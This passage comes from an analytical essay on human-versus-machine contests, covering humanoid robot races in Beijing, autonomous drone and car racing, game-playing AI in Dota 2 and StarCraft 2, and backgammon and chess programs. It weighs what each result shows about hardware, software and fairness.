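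The running milestone is met under the survey's definition, which requires only that a top lab could build such a robot within a year. Honor took one year from the start of development to the race, according to The Next Web, so the task was already feasible in about April 2025, although nobody could have known it then. The experts surveyed in 2016 gave a median of ten years for a 50% chance, or mid-2026, and their combined estimate was early 2028. Both dates were somewhat late. If the milestone required an actual 5 km race between a robot and the fastest humans, it would not yet be met, but that would be a judgement about which races people have organised.

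No later distance result seems to have replaced the one from April. *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* (Mukherjee, 2026) still cited it in November, and the next Beijing half-marathon is due on 18 April 2027.

### What changed in a year

The winning time fell by a factor of 3.2 between the two races. The winners came from different companies, so their robots differed in both body and software, and the times alone don't show how much each contributed.

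Honor's engineers emphasise the robot's hardware. Du Xiaodi, an engineer on the winning team, told reporters that they had modelled its long legs on elite human runners and adapted its liquid cooling from consumer electronics such as smartphones. The Next Web reports that Lightning is 169 cm tall, with a peak torque of 400 Nm and a coolant flow of more than four litres a minute. The taller robot that Huang and colleagues tested has leg joints with 330 Nm of torque and averaged 7.14 m/s over 100 m, a speed that Lightning nearly matched for 50 minutes.

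Leg length can explain very little of the improvement. Speed grows only with the square root of leg length, so Lightning would have needed legs about ten times as long as Tiangong Ultra's to run 3.2 times as fast from leg length alone. The robot itself was about 11 cm shorter than Tiangong Ultra.

Cooling is a better candidate, but it can explain only part of the improvement. Tiangong Ultra had air cooling in 2025 and averaged only two thirds of its top speed. Holding that top speed to the finish would have cut its time by a factor of about 1.5. The remaining factor of 2.1 had to come from a higher top speed, which takes stronger legs or better control, and probably both.

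The cause of the change in steering is easier to identify. *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (闫, 2026) reports that operators had to guide the robots throughout the 2025 race. In 2026, 18 robots finished in the autonomous category. Stronger motors don't help a robot detect bends in the road, so this part of the progress must come from sensors and software.

The finishing rate rose from 29% (6 of 21) to 46% (47 of 102). With so few robots in the first race, this difference is only about 1.6 standard errors. It's much less convincing than the improvement in speed, although BGR describes the second course as harder.

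X-Humanoid also entered both races, and BGR reports that it more than halved its winning time from 2025. The developer was the same in both years, but the robot's body was not. Tiangong Ultra weighed 55 kg in 2025, while The Straits Times' *After outrunning Usain Bolt, China’s robot champion races towards real-world work* gives 75 kg for the robot of that name in August 2026.

### The World Humanoid Robot Games

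Beijing also hosts the World Humanoid Robot Games, first held in August 2025. At the second Games, from 22 to 26 August 2026, robots ran 100 m in 8.64 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58, and also beat the human records for 400 m and 1,500 m. Global Times' *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026) gives the best results from both years:

| Event | 2025 | 2026 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
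| 100 m | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 2.5 times as fast |
| 400 m | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s | 2.3 times as fast |
| 1,500 m | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 | 2.8 times as fast |
| Standing high jump | 0.96 m | 3.40 m | 3.5 times as high |
| Standing long jump | 1.25 m | 4.83 m | 3.9 times as far |

The 1,500 m is the most relevant of these races to the milestone. Its winner averaged 10.6 m/s, slightly faster than the 400 m winner's 10.5 m/s, whereas human runners are much slower over 1,500 m than over 400 m. After 1,500 m at that pace, a robot could run the remaining 3.5 km of a 5 km race at 5.6 m/s, well below Lightning's half-marathon speed, and still match Aregawi's time. Heat builds up over minutes, so it is unknown whether the 1,500 m winner could have kept going.

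The jumps give a rough idea of how much stronger legs contributed. Jump length grows with the square of take-off speed, so jumping 3.9 times as far takes about twice the speed. That increase is nearly as large as the improvement in running, even though jumping needs no navigation and hardly any endurance. More powerful motors would explain progress in both events. Better control would also help, because a jumping robot has to apply its full torque with both legs at the right moment.

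The sprints provide the best evidence about software, since Tiangong Ultra ran three rounds within five days. Jack Guo, who leads its development, told Reuters that his team had brought three running strategies trained in simulation and used a different programme in each race:

preliminary: 9.39 s

semi-final: 8.86 s

final: 8.64 s

Guo estimated that by the semi-final his team had cut about half a second from the robot's response to the starting signal, which accounts for nearly all of the 0.53 seconds it gained between the first two rounds. Reacting sooner is an improvement in software, but it doesn't make the robot run faster. The last 0.22 seconds of the 0.75-second total gain came from a still faster reaction and stronger acceleration late in the race. There was no time to design new legs, but crews were repairing robots and bringing out backup machines between rounds, and Guo said that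 individual robots behaved differently.

Teams using the same robot model got similar results. In the 400 m final, three teams ran Honor's Lightning and finished in 39.45, 39.66 and 40.08 seconds, as Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026) reports. Tiangong Ultra won in 38.15 seconds, and its lead over the fastest Lightning was about twice the spread among the Lightning teams. In the 100 m preliminaries, three teams with Tiangong robots ran 9.32, 9.34 and 9.39 seconds, according to Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong' in 100-meter final* (2026). What the manufacturer supplied evidently mattered more than what each team added. Since a manufacturer can supply both the body and the control software, these times don't show how much each contributed.

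Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* points out that the records do not officially replace the human ones, because the robots competed in their own categories and conditions. AsiaOne's *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026) cites sport scientists who said that Tiangong Ultra did not run like Bolt or any other human. Tiangong Ultra also couldn't stop properly, and the sprinters ran into a crash mat at the end of the 100 m. After the semi-final, a small fire appeared in Tiangong Ultra's torso.

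The relay was far harder for the robots. Only one team completed the 4 × 100 m, and its time of 4:11.44 was more than seven times as long as four sprints of 8.64 seconds. Team member Shan Songjunjie said passing the baton was one of the biggest challenges, because large robots following fixed paths at speed could easily collide on a track 2.1 m wide. The relay requires each robot to adjust to another, which a solo sprint hardly tests.

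### AI progress or engineering

Chinese state media tend to present the races as evidence of progress in AI. 闫 writes that the half-marathon measures "the real progress China's embodied intelligence is making". Embodied intelligence is AI that acts through a physical body. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences interviewed by Tao and colleagues, credits advances in perception and decision-making, as well as in control and power systems. Outside the state media, DIGITIMES's *China's humanoid robot half-marathon highlights rapid advances in autonomy and system integration* (2026) also reports major gains in decision-making.

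Alan Fern, the roboticist who attributed Honor's win mainly to Chinese hardware, took a similar view of the sprints in The Business Times' *Chinese robots have beaten Usain Bolt’s 100 m record*. His own group set a record of 24.73 seconds in 2022, and he called the improvement to 9.39 seconds an "enormous achievement". But he thought it came mostly from better hardware and refined controls, without a technological breakthrough. He compared the races to Formula 1, where "we do not interpret every faster lap as a revolution in transportation". He was more impressed by a robot that returned a human opponent's tennis shots, because it had to react to something unpredictable.

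These views conflict less than they seem to, because "AI" covers both steering and balance. The change from human guides to autonomous finishers is real progress in steering, but modest by the standards of AI as a whole, since the robots followed a fenced course that many teams had rehearsed on. Michael Milford, who directs a robotics centre in Australia, compared this to self-driving cars, saying that one of them could cross a continent on highways three or four decades ago, but that they have only recently become safe enough for wide use.

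Balance at high speed also depends on AI, because the controllers learn it in simulation. Fern's "refined controls" include this kind of learning, so even by his account AI deserves some of the credit. How much is uncertain, and the races are poorly suited to measuring it because the teams improved everything at once. Guo expects more general AI to come later. He compared today's humanoids to the earliest cars and said that developers must first make the bodies controllable and reliable, then add smarter "brains" for complex tasks.

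X-Humanoid could test part of this without holding another race. Its Beijing showroom displays a Tiangong robot in the vest from the 2025 half-marathon. If that robot still works, engineers could retrain the 2026 running software for its lighter body and time it over 5 km. At its average speed in 2025, it took 38 minutes to run 5 km. Because the motors would be the same, any improvement would be due to the software.

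## Contests with the same machine or the same interface

Cassie, the two-legged robot that Oregon State University used to set a 100 m record in 2022, shows what new software can do without a new body. *Feedback Control of a Cassie Bipedal Robot* (2018) describes Cassie as about a metre tall and 31 kg, with five motors in each leg. The controller in that paper let the robot walk, stand and ride a Segway.

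In 2021 Cassie ran 5 km, a first for a two-legged robot of human scale according to Crowley and colleagues. Learned controllers of that period moved the real robot at no more than about 2 m/s, so the run must have taken roughly 40 minutes or more. In May 2022 a new controller doubled the speed. Cassie finished three official 100 m runs in 26.11, 24.37 and 27.38 seconds, which is 4.1 m/s at best. (Press reports put the record at 24.73 seconds, so somebody may have swapped two digits.)

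Much of the work was on Cassie's gait. Engineers had previously set by hand how many strides per second the robot should take at each speed, and what share of each stride a foot should spend in the air. Crowley and colleagues trained one neural network on many combinations of the two and searched for the best ones in simulation. The best gaits for fast running used long, infrequent steps with both feet off the ground for part of the time, although the team had expected quick steps to be necessary. Quick steps left each foot too little time to push.

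The record rules also required the robot to stop and stand still. At first Cassie managed this in fewer than one attempt in ten. When the software waited until one foot was at its highest point before switching to the standing controller, about two attempts in three succeeded. When it also commanded a slight backward speed, all of more than 20 attempts succeeded. Both changes were in software, though a spectator could easily have blamed the early falls on the robot's legs.

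The doubling in speed still overstates the improvement in general control. The sprint controller never learned to turn or step sideways, which left more of the network for running straight. A person steered, and steering errors caused most of the variation between runs. Operator error also caused two early falls. Earlier controllers had reached similar speeds in simulation, so the main advance was a controller that kept working on the real robot. The robot may have been physically able to run faster, since the simulated Cassie ran the 100 m in about 22 seconds, at a speed where the real one fell.

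### Seven kinds of inequality

Two controllers can take turns on one robot, but a human runner can't. When a person competes against a machine, somebody has to decide which differences to remove. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, sorted the differences into seven dimensions of fairness:

- input, or what each side perceives
- output, which covers the available actions and their speed, strength and precision
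- experience, meaning practice at this game and similar ones
- knowledge that others have compiled, such as a book of chess openings
- compute, or processing power
- psychological effects such as fear and fatigue
- common sense, meaning knowledge of the world outside the game

Contests between people usually regulate only input and output, for instance through weight classes. Spectators admire a person who calculates further ahead or stays calmer than an opponent, but may call the same advantage unfair in a machine.

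### Swift against three champions

Drone racing makes it fairly easy to give humans and AI the same machine, because human pilots already fly by remote control from beside the course, using a headset that shows video from the drone's camera. In June 2022, in a hangar near Zurich, the University of Zurich raced its program Swift against three champion pilots. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, report that all the drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion. The pilots practised on the track for a week. Each race was three laps of a 75 m course with seven gates.

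| Pilot | Races | Swift's wins | Pilot's best time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 | 17.956 s |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 | 18.746 s |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 | 21.160 s |

Swift's best time was 17.465 seconds. It won 15 of 25 races, but a program only as good as the pilots would do at least that well 21% of the time, so the races alone don't show that Swift was better. The timed laps are stronger evidence that it was faster, because there were hundreds of them, and Swift's were quicker on average and varied less. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting a gate, four from hitting the other drone, and only two from being slower than the pilot.

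Swift locates itself by finding the corners of the gates in the camera image and comparing them with a stored map. It combines this with readings from an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. A small neural network then sets the total thrust and the rate of rotation, the same two things a pilot controls. The remaining differences fall into the seven dimensions like this:

| Dimension | Swift | Pilots | Who benefits |
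|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 30 images a second, inertial sensor | 120 images a second, no feeling of acceleration | mixed |
| Output | 40 ms from sensing to action | 220 ms on average | Swift |
| Experience | 100 million simulated steps | a week on the track, after years of racing | unclear |
| Knowledge | stored map, motion model fitted to this track | track learned by flying it | probably Swift |
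| Compute | onboard computer | brain | no common unit |
| Psychological | no nerves, always flies at full pace | nerves, but can slow down when ahead | mixed |
| Common sense | no training in crash recovery, depends on familiar lighting | can carry on after a crash and adapt to new lighting | pilots |

A drone flying at 12.9 m/s, Swift's average speed in its best race, travels 2.8 m before a pilot's reaction takes effect and 0.5 m before Swift's does. Swift also left the start 120 ms earlier than the pilots on average, which is about a quarter of the gap between its best time and Vanover's.

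Faster reactions may account for some of the rest of Swift's lead, but Swift also chose different lines, with tighter turns than the pilots took. In one manoeuvre, a dive back through a lower gate, the pilots were quicker at the beginning and the end but slower overall. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift plans over a longer stretch of track, while people plan about one gate ahead. If that is right, part of its lead came from better decisions.

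The amount of practice is hard to compare. If each simulated step was one control decision, at 100 decisions per second, Swift trained for about 278 hours of simulated flight, which a workstation completed in 50 minutes. The team then corrected the simulation using about 50 seconds of real flight on the race track, during which fixed motion-capture cameras tracked the drone. Swift did not use those cameras in the races.

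### Lead weights and a slow lap

An AI drone has to carry a computer that a piloted drone doesn't need, so the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi put lead-filled copies of the computer and camera on the pilots' drones. In *On Your Own*, Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues (2025) compared TII's program with three professional pilots in an arena with motion capture. They then tested it against the fastest of them, the world champion Minchan Kim, in a hangar without motion capture.

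| Place | Contestant | Laps | Average lap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Kim | 196 | 4.71 s | 1.25 s |
| Arena | AI with its own sensors | 6 | 4.65 s | 0.22 s |
| Arena | AI with motion capture | 21 | 4.44 s | 0.11 s |
| Hangar | Kim | 63 | 5.80 s | 0.40 s |
| Hangar | AI with its own sensors | 45 | 6.02 s | 0.06 s |

The paper reports that the AI with its own sensors was 1.27% faster than Kim in the arena. That lead is half a standard error, and it depends on a single 15.75-second lap by Kim. Without that lap, Kim's average falls to 4.65 seconds, the same as the AI's, and his best lap was over half a second faster than the AI's best. Kim's lead in the hangar is more than four standard errors, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The AI could not use motion capture to tune itself there, but the course was also different, so comparing the two venues doesn't isolate the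 effect of tuning.

The two AI rows for the arena make a cleaner comparison because the drone was the same and the main change was how it determined its position. Near-perfect tracking with motion capture saved 0.21 seconds a lap, a little over two standard errors. This is a reasonable estimate of how much imperfect perception slowed the drone, though using motion capture in a race against Kim would have been grossly unfair.

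Both sides had equal motors but didn't use them equally. The drone could produce thrust of about seven times its weight, but TII's engineers planned its path as if it could produce only 3.8 times, to allow for errors in their model. The drone might have flown faster on the same hardware if they had trusted the model more.

The choice of human opponent also affects how hard the test is. The two other professionals were about 40% and 60% slower than Kim in the arena. TII's program later beat one of them in public demonstrations, including at the 2024 Abu Dhabi Grand Prix, but Kim would have been a much harder opponent.

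### The Abu Dhabi drone races

In April 2025, the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) and the Drone Champions League held drone races that neither the AI teams' engineers nor the human pilots' had designed. The organisers built the AI teams' drones, each with one camera and an inertial sensor. They banned outside tracking and did not let teams measure the course precisely. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) reports that the organisers designed the drone for the human pilots too, but it is unclear whether the pilots' version carried the weight of the AI's computer.

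A team from Delft University of Technology won the human-against-AI knockout by beating three world champions in a row. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) lists finishing times of 17.18 and 16.59 seconds for the team's drone in the first two heats, but none for its human opponents, and no time for either drone in the final. A program with an even chance in each heat would win all three one time in eight, so the victory is modest evidence that the program was better than its opponents.

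Two pilots who raced each other for the runner-up place took 19.14 and 19.71 seconds, 2.55 and 3.12 seconds longer than the Delft drone took in its better heat. The slower of the two had taken 24 seconds in the quarter-finals, and another pilot had taken 23. Their AI opponents did not finish those heats, so perhaps the pilots could fly carefully and still win.

The Delft team had to choose its level of risk before take-off, whereas a human pilot can adjust it during a lap. The team had trained several networks, some faster and some safer. The most reliable completed 88% of 43 flights, with a best time of about 23 seconds, while the one that won the solo time trial completed five of seven. The team ended up flying its fastest network against the humans.

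Standard equipment can have faults that affect one side more than the other. The long camera cables on the organisers' drone bent under load and picked up interference, which corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images in ten recorded flights. The program could still complete the course with half its images damaged, but one flight with 75% damaged ended in a crash.

The second championship took place on 21 and 22 January 2026, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Abu Dhabi Drone Championship highlights advances in autonomous flight*. Kim beat TII's drone five heats to four in a best-of-nine final. The last heat made the headlines but provided very little information, because someone who had thought Kim equally likely to win 60% or 40% of heats against this drone should raise the probability of the higher figure only from 50% to 60% after a 5–4 result.

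DroneDJ's *Humans vs. AI drones* (2026) states that the AI had to see "almost exactly the way a human pilot does". That is roughly true of the single camera but leaves out the inertial sensor, which has no counterpart in a pilot's headset. Another advantage was that the AI could not get nervous. Dajani's *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (2026), published on TII's own website, reports that Kim said afterwards he "couldn't even breathe" while flying. Neither advantage can explain why the AI lost.

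TII researcher Aaesha Al Shehhi gave a better explanation: Kim could recover after a crash and the AI's drone could not. In the last heat it clipped a gate and was out. Other drones were also a problem for nearly every program. In TII's earlier study, three of the AI's four crashes in the hangar were collisions with Kim, who recovered from two of them. Delft's drone came third in a four-drone race in 2025 because it could not detect the others and flew into one. In a four-drone race in January 2026, two drones hit gates almost immediately and only one finished. A solo time trial on identical drones would not have revealed this weakness.

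### Racing cars, real and simulated

A2RL also races cars, and all the AI teams use the same sensors. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) lists three laser scanners, four radars and seven cameras. In the first event, in 2024, the best AI car was 10 seconds slower than the professional driver Daniil Kvyat, although the AI cars improved drastically in the second season. Kvyat could feel the car's acceleration, which a drone pilot can't, but he was also the only contestant who could get hurt. Fear of crashing would have slowed him down, which makes his lead more impressive.

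In a racing simulator, the cars can be exactly equal. Sony's program Gran Turismo Sophy, published in 2022, raced as a team of four against four top human players of the game Gran Turismo. It lost the first contest in July 2021 and won the second that October. The program received positions and speeds as numbers from the game, while the humans had to judge them from a screen.

Kaufmann and colleagues point out that simulated contests also give a program the advantage of training in an exact replica of the test. Cassie fell at 5 m/s because the real robot differed from the simulated one. Sophy faced no such difference, so its win shows excellent driving but does not show that the skill would transfer to a real car.

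### Video games and fast hands

In some video games, winning depends heavily on how fast a player can see and click. In Dota 2, two teams of five battle each other, and each player controls one hero. In StarCraft 2, each player commands a whole army. Canaan and colleagues describe complaints about the interfaces used by programs for both games.

OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 program, received a list of facts about the game instead of a picture. It always had the health and attack strength of every unit in sight, which a person has to find by clicking on each unit. It could also select an ability and a target directly, without moving a mouse. A Motherboard article called this "basically cheating". OpenAI limited the program's reaction time to 200 milliseconds, in theory similar to a person's. Even so, the AI researcher Mike Cook saw it interrupt spells and coordinate attacks in ways that looked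 impossible for humans. The delay did not remove the program's advantages in information and precision.

Players also objected to simplified rules, such as a reduced choice of heroes and no fights with a powerful monster called Roshan. OpenAI had removed most of these simplifications, though not the limit on heroes, by the time the program lost to professionals in August 2018 and beat OG, the world champions, in April 2019.

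The two results together are better evidence about the program's decisions than the win alone. If the interface was about the same both times, its bias cancels out when the earlier and later versions are compared, leaving the program as the main change. But the opponents differed and there were few games, so this is only a rough version of the Cassie comparison.

OpenAI then let the public play against the program for four days, and it won 99.4% of competitive games. But one team beat it ten times in a row. A team with an even chance in each game would do that about once in 1,000 attempts, so these players had probably found a weakness that the program's fast reactions and complete data did not make up for.

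AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft 2 program, beat the professionals TLO and MaNa in private matches. It could observe the whole map at once, except for areas that the game hides from both sides. DeepMind then made it move a camera around the map as a human does, and MaNa won the live match that followed. The camera may have made the difference, but this was only one match, and MaNa had already played against AlphaStar. Measuring the camera's effect would take many games by the same trained program with and without the restriction, or by two versions with equal training.

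Most critics cared more about AlphaStar's control of its units, because it could direct many of them at once with inhuman efficiency. Limiting the average number of actions would not have solved this, because a program limited to 300 actions a minute could do nothing for 50 seconds and then make 30 actions a second in the decisive fight. An effective limit also has to restrict actions over short periods.

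The later version of AlphaStar that could beat 99.8% of human players had a limit on its speed, so inhuman speed wasn't necessary to beat almost everyone.

### Can any comparison be fair?

Canaan and colleagues conclude that no completely fair comparison between a human and an AI exists, because the AI would have to be "essentially equivalent to a flesh and blood human". It would need to have grown up as a person to have the same experience and common sense, and it would need to be able to feel fear.

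Another way to even the contest is to give the human the machine's advantages. A chess player could have the program's opening book, then spare boards for trying out moves, and eventually the program itself, which would then be choosing the moves for both sides. Taking tools away from the machine has no clear stopping point either, because a determined critic can describe everything it does as mere calculation.

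This argument works against the claim they were attacking, that winning a game proves human-level intelligence. It does much less damage to narrower claims. The result of a race between a person and a program can be written as

gap in results = gap in decisions + gap in bodies + gap in senses + gap in reactions + noise

Using identical drones removes any difference in hardware, even if other differences remain, such as the human pilots' life experience. Swift therefore did not win because of stronger motors.

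A remaining difference between competitors makes the result more convincing if it handicapped the winner, and it needs further tests only if it helped the winner. Swift's camera delivered a quarter as many images per second as the pilots' did, so a better frame rate can't explain its speed. Kim beat TII's drone despite reacting more slowly.

Engineers could measure how much quick reactions help Swift on a given track by adding 180 milliseconds to its delay, retraining it and seeing how much speed it loses on the same drone. The pilots' lack of an inertial sensor and Swift's lack of common sense would not affect the measurement. The remote-controlled and autonomous Honor robots in Beijing allowed a similar comparison of steering, but they made too few runs for a reliable result.

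No experiment of this kind can combine all seven dimensions into one verdict on who is more intelligent. Some dimensions, such as compute, have no agreed unit. Canaan and colleagues mention energy, money and the number of positions searched as possible measures of compute, and a program could easily be ahead on one and behind on another.

### What equal terms cost

A restriction that makes a contest fairer also changes the machine being tested. A rescue service that wants a drone to search a burning building has no reason to slow the drone's reactions to human speed or remove its inertial sensor. The service should test the unrestricted drone, because a race with those restrictions would underestimate it. Canaan and colleagues make the same point about games, noting that a real-world task may need a high rate of actions and access to more data than a person could process.

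Restrictions can also make a contest test a different skill. If a Dota program must read the screen, it may do poorly because of weak vision rather than weak strategy. Requiring it to move a real mouse with a robotic arm would add the problem of controlling the arm. Placing its own stones would not have made AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, a better player. Adding random errors to imitate stress would be even stranger, since engineers would be deliberately making the program worse to copy something that human players try to overcome.

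Matching the machines can also put humans at a disadvantage. The lead weight on Kim's drone made it as heavy as the AI's, but no pilot would carry it in an ordinary race. With the weight on, the experiment compares two ways of flying the same machine. TII would have to remove it to find out whether a person or an AI can get round the course faster.

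## Famous machine victories whose meaning was disputed

On 15 July 1979, in Monte Carlo, a program called BKG 9.8 beat Luigi Villa 7–1 at backgammon, a game in which dice decide how far the pieces may move. It was the first program to beat a reigning world champion at a board game. Villa had won the world title the day before. Each side put up $2,500, and the winner took it all.

Backgammon players race 15 pieces each around a board of 24 points and then take them off. A player who lands on a point holding a single opposing piece sends that piece back to the start. Before rolling, a player may offer to double the stake, and the opponent must accept or concede the game at the current stake.

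The program's author, Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon University, made large claims for the match. Berliner (1980), in *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*, called it the most important result so far in contests between machines and humans. But he was also its most careful critic, and in a second article, *Computer Backgammon* (1980), he went through it game by game:

| Game | Winner | Points | BKG–Villa | What happened |
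|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BKG | 2 | 2–0 | BKG started well and kept its lead |
| 2 | BKG | 1 | 3–0 | Villa declined a double that experts thought he should accept |
| 3 | BKG | 2 | 5–0 | BKG wrongly accepted a double, then Villa's rolls forced him to expose pieces |
| 4 | Villa | 1 | 5–1 | BKG declined a double |
| 5 | BKG | 2 | 7–1 | BKG was behind in the race but rolled better |

In the fifth game, BKG's dice beat Villa's by 31 pips (steps on the board) over 12 turns each. One roll has a standard deviation of 4.3 pips, so the difference over 24 rolls has a standard deviation of

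4.3 × √24 ≈ 21 pips

A player gets that lucky in about one of every 14 such stretches. Even then, BKG had only about a 20% chance of winning the game before it rolled a double six and took off its last four pieces.

If Villa had won games 3 and 5 at the same stakes, he would have led 5–3 instead of losing 7–1. This reconstruction is rough because players double differently at different scores, but it shows how much of the margin came from two games that Berliner himself called lucky.

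Berliner's later analysis found that BKG had missed the best play in eight of the 73 positions where it had a choice, while Villa had made the correct play almost every time. Berliner also had the program choose moves in Villa's positions, and its choices differed from Villa's in 29 of 80. One of those 29 was clearly better and seven were clearly worse, and Berliner didn't feel qualified to judge the other 21. He concluded that Villa was the better player and told him so after the match.

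A 7-point match is also very short. Berliner thought a good intermediate player would win one against a world-class player about a third of the time. The bookmakers' odds, after removing their margin, gave BKG a 37.5% chance. Suppose someone had considered it equally likely that BKG was Villa's equal or only a good intermediate player. By Bayes' rule, the win should have raised the probability that it was his equal from 50% to just 60%:

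odds after the win = 1 × (1/2) / (1/3) = 1.5

Villa may not have taken the program seriously at first, because it played through a robot that bumped into things and had got tangled in the stage curtain at the opening ceremony. But he had his own money at stake, and the analysis found no serious errors in his play, so this explains little of his loss.

### What BKG had achieved

BKG's other results are better evidence of progress than the match. An earlier version had won 56% of the points against the best commercial backgammon machine, while a version from shortly before the match won 78% in 100 games. On textbook problems, its score rose from 45% to 66%.

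Berliner attributed the improvement to a change in how the program valued positions. The program compared the legal moves for its roll and chose the one leading to the highest-valued position, without searching further ahead. One early version sorted positions into classes, such as a pure race or a blocking game, and used a different formula for each. Similar positions near the border between two classes could get very different values, so the program made bad moves to cross the border or avoid crossing it. The new version changed the weights in its formula gradually as the position changed. It also contained 15–20% more backgammon knowledge, which Berliner thought far too little to explain the improvement.

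*The Computers*, a backgammon player's account from around that time, describes an older machine that made a move guaranteeing a triple loss whatever its opponent rolled next. BKG also made mistakes, but according to Berliner only the very best players could notice them. So BKG had become good at backgammon, though the match didn't show that it was better than Villa.

### TD-Gammon's longer matches

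In the 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. After each move, it adjusted its estimate of the previous position towards its estimate of the new one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, reports three series against top players:

| Version | Games | Result, points | Points per game |
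|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

Version 2.0 played its 38 games at the World Cup of Backgammon, and Tech Monitor described a result there as a 19–19 draw. Tech Monitor's report and Tesauro's can both be right if Tech Monitor counted games and Tesauro counted points, since doubled games are worth more.

The series in the table are too short to establish the steady improvement they appear to show. With an illustrative standard deviation of 3 points per game, each average has a standard error of more than 0.4 points, about twice the difference between the first version and the last. Better evidence comes from Bill Robertie, a former world champion who played and analysed the program. He estimated that version 1.0 would lose 0.2 to 0.25 points per game to world-class players and that version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a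 point of them. He estimated that BKG would lose 0.3 to 0.4 points per game. At that rate, BKG should have finished its five games against Villa about two points behind, but it finished six ahead.

Tesauro also describes a way to judge single moves, called a rollout. A computer sets up the position after each candidate move and plays it to the end several thousand times with different dice rolls. The move with the best average result counts as correct, and the gap between the averages measures how bad a mistake was. This removes most of the luck because the judgment doesn't depend on what the players rolled next.

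A rollout depends on the program that plays out the positions, and that program may share the weaknesses of the one being tested. Tesauro argues that this matters less than one would expect. TD-Gammon's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point, but the positions after two candidate moves are so similar that most of the error cancels out when the program compares them. Experts trusted rollouts by weaker programs for choosing moves, but less for doubling decisions.

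Human players also tested some of TD-Gammon's judgements. For 30 years, experts had answered certain opening rolls by moving a piece to an exposed but promising point. TD-Gammon's rollouts favoured a quieter move with one of the back pieces. Some top players, who had no reason to overrate the program, tried it and did well in tournaments, and within a few years almost everyone had switched.

In 1998, TD-Gammon lost a 100-game series to Malcolm Davis by 8 points, although rollouts indicated that it moved its pieces more accurately, losing 0.050 points per game to errors compared with 0.183 for Davis. It lost 32 points in a single game after doubling when it shouldn't have, and would have been 24 points ahead without that game. The double was a mistake, so the loss wasn't entirely bad luck, but the result is a poor measure of how well the program moved its pieces.

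### Subtracting the dice

Modern backgammon software corrects results for luck much as AIVAT does in poker, with dice rolls in place of cards. GNU Backgammon's *Overall rating* defines a luck-adjusted result as the actual result corrected by the total luck and describes it as an unbiased measure of the players' strength.

Veldhuizen (2008), in *error rate and match winning chances*, quotes an example that Christian Anthon had worked out on the program's mailing list. The winner of a match had gained 20.3 percentage points from lucky rolls, and the loser had lost 12.1 from unlucky ones. The winner presumably started with a 50% chance and ended at 100%:

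gain from luck = 20.3 + 12.1 = 32.4 points

gain from skill = 50 − 32.4 = 17.6 points

About two thirds of the gain was luck, and the luck-adjusted result was 67.6%. By the program's estimate, the winner still played better than the loser.

Adjusting for luck can also erase an apparent difference in strength. GNU Backgammon won 56 of 100 matches against Snowie, another strong program, but a luck-adjusted analysis found the two equally strong. Each match was played to 7 points, the same length as the single match between BKG and Villa.

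### Deep Blue's chips

Chess has no dice, and the dispute over IBM's computer Deep Blue was mostly about its speed. In May 1997, Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 3½–2½. *Silicon Champions of the Game* (Peterson, 1997) calls this the first match victory by a computer over a reigning world chess champion. Deep Blue's developers received the $100,000 Fredkin Prize, which a computer scientist had established in 1980 for this achievement.

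Six games are a small sample, even in a game without dice. Deep Blue won two, lost one and drew three. When two equally good players play three decisive games, each has a 50% chance of winning at least two, so the match could not show which was better. In the last game, which lasted just over an hour, Deep Blue sacrificed a knight using a move from its prepared openings, so its programmers and advisers deserve some of the credit for that game.

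Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second using 480 chips built only for chess, with circuits that generated moves and scored positions. UC Irvine's course page *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) reports that Cray Blitz, the leading program of 1983, examined 40,000 to 50,000 positions a second, and that programs on fast personal computers in 1997 were only a little faster. Deep Blue was therefore roughly 4,000 times as fast as an ordinary chess program on a personal computer of its time.

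That speed bought less extra foresight than it might seem. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves. A standard shortcut skips lines that can't affect the choice, and at best it reduces the work to about √35 ≈ 6 moves at each level of the search. Looking one move further ahead for one side then takes six times as long:

6⁴ = 1,296

6⁵ = 7,776

A 4,000-fold increase in speed therefore adds between four and five levels, or a little over two moves for each side, which is still a large advantage in chess.

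The backgammon expert Kit Woolsey, whom Tesauro quotes, considered chess computers dumb machines that calculated faster than people, whereas TD-Gammon learned from experience. Deep Blue's speed distorts the result if the aim is to measure human-like judgement, but its chips were part of the capability if the aim is to measure good chess by any method. The chips also needed good software, because a faster search still chooses bad moves if its scoring formula is poor.

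### Faster computers and better chess programs

Chess ratings make it possible to estimate how much hardware contributed over a longer period. According to ChessBase, program ratings rose from roughly 1400 in 1970 to almost 4000 about 50 years later, or around 50 points a year. One can run the same program at several speeds to find out how many points a doubling is worth, multiply by the number of doublings, and attribute the rest to software. With illustrative values of 50 points per doubling and one doubling every two years, hardware accounts for

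25 × 50 = 1,250 of 2,600 points ≈ 48%

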